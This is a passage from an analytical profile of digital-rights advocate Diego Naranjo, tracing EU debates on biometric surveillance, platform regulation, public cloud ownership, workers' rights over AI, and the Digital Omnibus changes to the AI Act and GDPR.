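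Most of the article was about facial recognition. Roethig and Naranjo warned that cameras outside a company's headquarters could help it identify protesters, and that the police could use footage of a march to find its leaders. Workers who feared for their jobs might then stay at home. The article included no case in which an employer had used facial recognition this way.

They wanted the AI Act to ban biometric mass surveillance by companies as well as public authorities, and wanted collective agreements to govern AI used in recruitment and appraisals. The Commission's draft let the companies that sell such systems assess their own compliance. They compared this to leaving a fox to guard the henhouse. The final law still relies on self-assessment for most high-risk systems. It bans emotion recognition at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and requires employers to inform workers'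 representatives before using a high-risk system, but not to bargain with them.

In the second half of 2021, Naranjo turned to the business model of the large platforms. In Social Europe's *Move fast and break Big Tech’s power*, he described what the scholar Shoshana Zuboff calls "surveillance capitalism". Platforms collect personal data to sell targeted advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer, and divisive material helps to keep them there. Users who want to leave lose their contacts. He blamed politicians on both sides of the Atlantic for choosing not to regulate, and presented three proposals from EDRi:

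- The EU should phase out advertising based on surveillance.
- It should regulate how platforms are designed and run, without encouraging them to delete lawful posts. He mentioned Palestinian activists whom social media had silenced.
- It should enforce competition law and make the largest platforms interoperable, so that someone could leave Facebook and still reach friends there.

The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, both adopted in 2022, met only some of EDRi's demands. The Digital Services Act banned targeted advertising to minors and advertising based on sensitive data such as religion, but left the rest of the business model in place. The Digital Markets Act required interoperability for the largest messaging services. EDRi had also wanted it to cover social networks and to let other companies supply the content moderation and recommendations, but the act did neither.

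### Reclaim Your Face and the first draft of the AI Act

Roethig and Naranjo called for the same ban as Reclaim Your Face, a campaign that EDRi coordinated and UNI Europa supported. Digital Watch's *European NGOs launch ‘Reclaim Your Face’ campaign against facial recognition* reported that about a dozen groups started the campaign in late 2020, asking for a ban on biometric mass surveillance and more openness about existing systems. Police in Germany had already tested facial recognition on travellers at a Berlin railway station and used biometric surveillance on G20 protesters in Hamburg, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Reclaim Your Face*.

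The campaign also became a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that the Commission must formally answer if it reaches a million signatures. By May 2022 it had just over 70,000, and the campaign's influence came mainly through Parliament.

The campaigners accepted some uses of biometrics. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023) distinguishes verification from identification. Verification compares a face with a single stored template, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification compares a face with many templates, such as those on a police watchlist. A camera doing this at a distance has to scan everyone who walks past, even if the police are looking for one person. The guide therefore calls remote biometric identification "many-to-many" matching and treats it as mass surveillance however short the watchlist is.

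In April 2021 the Commission proposed banning the police from using remote biometric identification live in public spaces, with exceptions. The police could still use it on recorded footage, and companies and other authorities could continue using it within data protection law. The European Data Protection Supervisor regretted that the draft did not contain a full ban, according to Biometric Update's *European data protection regulator argues biometric surveillance restrictions not strong enough*.

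In a letter of 10 May 2022, published by ARTICLE 19 (2022), EDRi and 52 other organisations asked members of Parliament to extend the ban to private companies and all public bodies, include identification from recordings, and delete the exceptions. Naranjo is not among the three people who signed as individuals. His article with Roethig is the clearest evidence of his own position.

### The final rules on facial recognition

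Governments wanted the exceptions for rare but serious cases. A camera network may find an abducted child, or a known suspect who is about to carry out an attack, faster than officers carrying a photograph. A court can approve each search, and the system can delete the data of everyone who does not match. Recorded footage matters even more for ordinary investigations, in which detectives already search video by eye. In December 2022, over objections from Germany, the Council adopted a position that EDRi said would weaken the ban.

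EDRi compared any exception to a hole in a bucket. A city that wants to find an abducted child within minutes has to install suitable cameras and software beforehand, and can then use them for something else. EDRi also pointed to trials in London in which only about 19% of the matches were correct. Those were early trials with few matches, and the technology has since improved. But a more accurate system would still scan everyone, so accuracy was secondary to the argument.

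On 14 June 2023 Parliament voted to ban live biometric identification in public, without the police exceptions, and several other uses of AI, including predictive policing and emotion recognition in certain sectors (Social Europe, *European Parliament on AI Act*, 2023). Biometric Update noted during the trilogue that this position still allowed some identification from recordings.

The exceptions returned in the December 2023 deal. Truthout quoted Jakubowska as saying that "some human rights safeguards have been won", but that the overall package on biometric surveillance was "at best lukewarm".

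Under the adopted law, the police may use live identification in public only to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. They also need a national law that permits it and approval from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. The ban has applied since February 2025. It does not cover borders or migration detention centres, which the Act excludes from its definition of public space.

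The rules are looser for identifying people in recorded footage. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act does not ban this use, but treats it as high-risk and requires authorisation and a specific target. Governments may adopt stricter national rules for both kinds of identification. The guide also says that the Act already prohibits remote identification by companies and by authorities other than the police. That reading is optimistic, because the restriction comes mainly from the GDPR, which generally forbids using biometric data to identify people but allows exceptions.

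EDRi got a ban on some police uses, which industry and conservative lawmakers had resisted, but none of its three changes in full. It also feared that the exceptions would help legalise live facial recognition, which no EU country had explicitly permitted before. In 2025 Hungary passed a law allowing facial recognition at Pride events. Legal experts considered this a breach of the Act, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*.

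Chander led EDRi's work on the AI Act as a whole, and EDRi (2024) credits Jakubowska with leading its advocacy on facial recognition. Naranjo supervised both and coordinated the network's campaigns. He also argued publicly for the ban in 2021, but nothing he published shows that he drafted or negotiated amendments on biometrics.

### Departure from EDRi

Naranjo announced his departure on 12 December 2023, a few days after the AI Act deal. In the announcement, published by EDRi, he mentioned artificial intelligence only as one of the fields, along with platform regulation and encryption, in which EDRi had built wider coalitions. He most directly claimed as an achievement his leadership of the discussions on EDRi's policy recommendations for the 2024 European elections. He hoped the recommendations would guide European digital policy over the following decade. He planned to take some time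 for himself before returning to human rights work.

He left on 12 January 2024, and EDRi announced Jakubowska as his successor on 27 February.

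## Independent adviser since 2024: AI at work, public ownership and the Digital Omnibus

Since leaving EDRi, Naranjo has advised non-profits on human rights and technology and taught EU advocacy. Little of his work from 2024 and early 2025 is public. Since then, he has worked mainly on AI in the workplace and the EU's plan to loosen its digital laws.

### Roles after EDRi

In late 2025, Naranjo's Bluesky profile listed two positions besides his advisory work: president of the EMAlumni Association and advisory board member of the World Ethical Data Foundation, which promotes responsible uses of data and AI. The association's website names Hélène Bauwens as president and lists Naranjo as a board member who joined to "drive advocacy actions". He probably became president after the association last updated that page. His own profile is the only evidence for his role at the foundation.

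He also announced that he would teach for the first time at the EU Advocacy Academy in Brussels, on 26 and 27 November 2025. His session was a case study of a campaign he had led with digital rights groups, which he did not name.

### The case for public clouds

On 26 September 2025, Naranjo and Jan Willem Goudriaan published *Europe’s Digital Future Demands Public Ownership And Worker Control* in Social Europe. Goudriaan is general secretary of EPSU, the European federation of public service unions, which sponsored the article, so it is union advocacy as well as Naranjo's own opinion. They addressed it to the European Commission, which was about to publish its "Apply AI Strategy", a plan to spread the use of AI in industry and public services.

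Goudriaan and Naranjo began with the data that public authorities hold, such as health, court and school records, which staff could accidentally feed into a language model by using commercial AI tools. They also mentioned the US Cloud Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the servers are in Europe. In June 2025, Microsoft France's head of public and legal affairs told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French public data would never be handed over in this way. Goudriaan and Naranjo therefore wanted publicly owned European clouds under democratic control, as well as worker-owned cloud services.

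The Cloud Act is a good reason to avoid American providers, but a private European company would also solve that problem. Competing companies can spread the cost of security and research over many customers, and a ministry can leave a bad supplier more easily than it can close one it owns. In 2012, France put public money into two "sovereign" cloud companies, Cloudwatt and Numergy. Neither won enough customers, and Cloudwatt closed in 2020. But moving data and software between large providers is slow and expensive, so competition protects customers less than it seems to.

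In October 2025 Naranjo shared an article about an Amazon outage that had made Signal unreachable. The outage illustrated the danger of relying on a few providers, but a single large public cloud would have the same weakness.

Public ownership would also give governments more control over sensitive data, which is awkward for Naranjo, who spent years campaigning against state surveillance. He and his co-author asked for democratic oversight but did not explain who would stop an interior ministry from searching health records in a public cloud. Preventing such searches would depend in large part on data protection law.

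The Commission's strategy, published twelve days after the article and too soon to have been influenced by it, concentrated on faster adoption of AI. *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026) mentions a Cloud and AI Development Act among the newer proposals. When the Commission first announced that law, it wanted to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity. Goudriaan and Naranjo had warned that more data centres could derail climate goals, though the public clouds they proposed would need data centres too.

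### Bargaining over AI at work

Goudriaan and Naranjo also wanted EU legislation giving workers rights to information, consultation and bargaining over AI. They said that nurses, teachers and civil servants often had no part in designing or testing the systems they would have to use. Their model was an existing agreement between unions and central government employers, which requires employers to negotiate over new technology and keep a human in command. Both sides had asked the Commission to turn the agreement into law.

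The Commission may well refuse. It turned down a similar request in 2018, for an agreement on informing and consulting civil servants. EPSU and Goudriaan sued, and in 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission was free to decline. Still, bargaining is probably the more practical of the article's demands, because it needs no new infrastructure and unions can already negotiate under national law.

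Much of this bargaining would be about algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work. The familiar example is a ride-hailing app that decides which driver gets a passenger, but a warehouse or call centre may also use software to set targets and score its staff. Goudriaan and Naranjo cited an OECD survey in which 79% of workplaces had adopted at least one such tool.

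The figure is accurate for Europe, with some qualifications. The OECD surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries, and 79% was the average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain. It was 90% in the United States and 40% in Japan. A firm counted if it used just one tool, even one without AI, so a firm with ordinary monitoring software could count the same as one whose software decides whom to dismiss. Managers often thought the tools improved their decisions, but they also worried about unclear accountability and logic they could not follow.

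The 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which questioned workers, gives a better idea of how many people this affects. It found that algorithmic management influenced the work of 42.3% of EU workers, according to FES Future of Work (2025), part of Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation. The two figures are compatible, since a firm may use a tool on only some of its staff. The lower figure is still high enough to support the case for union involvement.

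### The Digital Omnibus and the Liberties submission

Goudriaan and Naranjo had asked for "full and timely implementation" of the AI Act just as the Commission was preparing to change it. On 16 September 2025 the Commission had asked for evidence on how to simplify EU rules on data, cybersecurity and AI, according to Inside Privacy's *Commission collects feedback to simplify rules on data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence*. The same day Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called for a pause in the Act's high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood. Goudriaan and Naranjo quoted Draghi in support of public provision but did not mention that he disagreed with them on this.

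The Commission published the resulting package, the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November, with one proposal on the AI Act and another on data protection, privacy, data sharing and cybersecurity. It argued that simpler rules would make European companies more competitive, and estimated that the changes could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. In *The Digital Omnibus*, Ponce Del Castillo expected large US providers to benefit most, because EU companies attract far less AI investment than American ones.

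In October, Naranjo said he had helped the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a network of 21 national groups, prepare its response to the Commission's request. It is unclear how much of the text he wrote. The passages on the ePrivacy Directive and the withdrawn ePrivacy Regulation are closest to his earlier work.

Liberties' *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025) accepted some simplification. It agreed with the data protection authorities that organisations should have to keep records only of data processing likely to create a high risk. But it opposed exempting companies from record-keeping on the basis that they had fewer than 750 employees. It also supported keeping the consent rule for reading information on people's devices, because the rule protects against state and commercial surveillance as well as cookies.

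On AI, Liberties opposed any delay. It also opposed wider exemptions from the high-risk category, which might leave tools that rank or score people without oversight. It wanted to keep the duty to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, even where the GDPR requires another assessment, because the two assessments cover different things.

Liberties' answer to the case for a delay was only partly convincing. Companies said they could not comply without technical standards, which turn legal requirements into things engineers can test. If the rules applied before the standards were ready, companies might have to build a compliance system and then rebuild it. Liberties replied that industry representatives were mainly responsible for the late standards. But companies were not to blame for governments' slowness in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the Act.

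### What the AI deal changed for workers

Naranjo's most recent documented public work is a talk on the AI Act and workers' rights at a conference in Berlin on 29 and 30 April 2026, while the AI proposal was still being negotiated. EPSU, the German union ver.di and the Friedrich Ebert Foundation's work programme organised the conference. According to FES Future of Work's *Modern Public Services in Europe* (2026), he gave the European perspective after a keynote on digital local government, and Goudriaan also spoke. The organisers published slides by four other speakers but not his, so only his topic is on record.

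Researchers at the conference presented early findings from Austria, Spain, Denmark and Estonia. They found that digitalisation changed how public employees worked but did not automatically reduce staff numbers or working hours. This fits with how Naranjo and Goudriaan emphasise bargaining and training more than job losses.

Negotiators reached a deal about a week later, on 7 May. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, as Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reported, and the law has been in force since 27 July.

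The largest change for workers is a sixteen-month delay. The AI Act classes many systems used in recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and performance monitoring as high-risk, and the rules for them will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay also applies to employers' duties, including human oversight and the duty to inform workers and their representatives. The ban on emotion recognition at work is unaffected.

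The Commission wanted the rules to start soon after standards or guidance were available, and by December 2027 at the latest for these systems (CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*). Parliament and the Council made that the fixed start date. This gives companies certainty, but the rules can no longer start sooner, even if the standards are ready.

For some products the delay could become permanent. Under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the high-risk rules cover a system already on the market when they start to apply only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a CV-screening program in November 2027 can keep selling the same model, and employers can keep using it, without meeting those rules. The original Act already had this exemption, but the delay gives companies sixteen more months to qualify. Software changes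 often, so many products will probably lose the exemption eventually. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, which matters for the workers EPSU represents.

The law also weakened the duty to train staff. Employers must take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

Liberties had more success on exemptions. The Commission had proposed letting companies skip registration for systems in sensitive areas that they judged not to be high-risk. The final law still requires companies to register these systems, though with less information, and to document their reasoning. Lawmakers also added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

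### The GDPR proposal and workers' access to data

The second proposal is still in Parliament. Two of its changes to the GDPR could matter for people managed by software.

One proposed change concerns the right to obtain a copy of one's personal data. Employers complain that lawyers use it to collect evidence cheaply, and that searching years of emails for one former employee can take days. Under the proposal, an organisation could resist a request made for purposes other than data protection, such as an employment dispute.

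The other concerns decisions made entirely by software. The GDPR sometimes allows these if they are necessary for a contract. A worker can now argue that an automated decision was not necessary because a human could have made it just as well. Under the proposal, that argument would no longer be enough by itself.

In *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Turki (2026) describes how Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec tested the changes on four past workplace cases for the European Trade Union Institute. In one, six Uber drivers had used the right of access to find out how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set pay and used ratings. An Amsterdam appeal court ruled for the drivers in 2023. In another, four drivers challenged the closure of their accounts after software flagged possible fraud, and the court found no meaningful human involvement in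 three of the closures. The researchers concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position under the proposal. They work for a union institute, and judges might interpret the new wording narrowly, but the cases show that drivers can't easily challenge a decision without knowing how the company made it.

*Everywhere at Once*, from Wolters Kluwer Legal Blogs, raises the more basic concern that the GDPR and the AI Act follow a consumer logic and may never have offered workers robust protection. If so, defending both laws would not be enough, and the bargaining rights that Naranjo and Goudriaan wanted would matter more.

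Businesses want the GDPR changes. *Wirtschaft will Entlastung beim Datenschutz* (2026), from Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry, reports a survey in which nine in ten German companies called for reform of the GDPR and its supervision, and half said data protection hindered their use of AI.

National governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, which would have left some information that could identify a person outside the GDPR. But they supported clearer grounds for training AI on personal data and more exceptions to cookie consent, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main employers' organisation,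 called the Council's retreat a step in completely the wrong direction. The trilogue can begin once Parliament has its own position.

On 30 October 2025, Naranjo commented on the lobbying behind such laws in response to a study by the watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. They had found that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from the €113 million they counted in 2023, and had almost 900 lobbyists. Naranjo remembered a huge gap between civil society and Big Tech in 2014, and wrote that it was "just exploding now". The increase in spending supports his point about industry, but the figures do not measure civil society's resources, which he said had also grown.

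A year later, *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) described a massive campaign by technology companies against EU data protection, with support from Germany and Ireland. A week earlier, under an Irish presidency, the Council had agreed not to narrow the definition of personal data, which suggests that the campaign has not decided the outcome.
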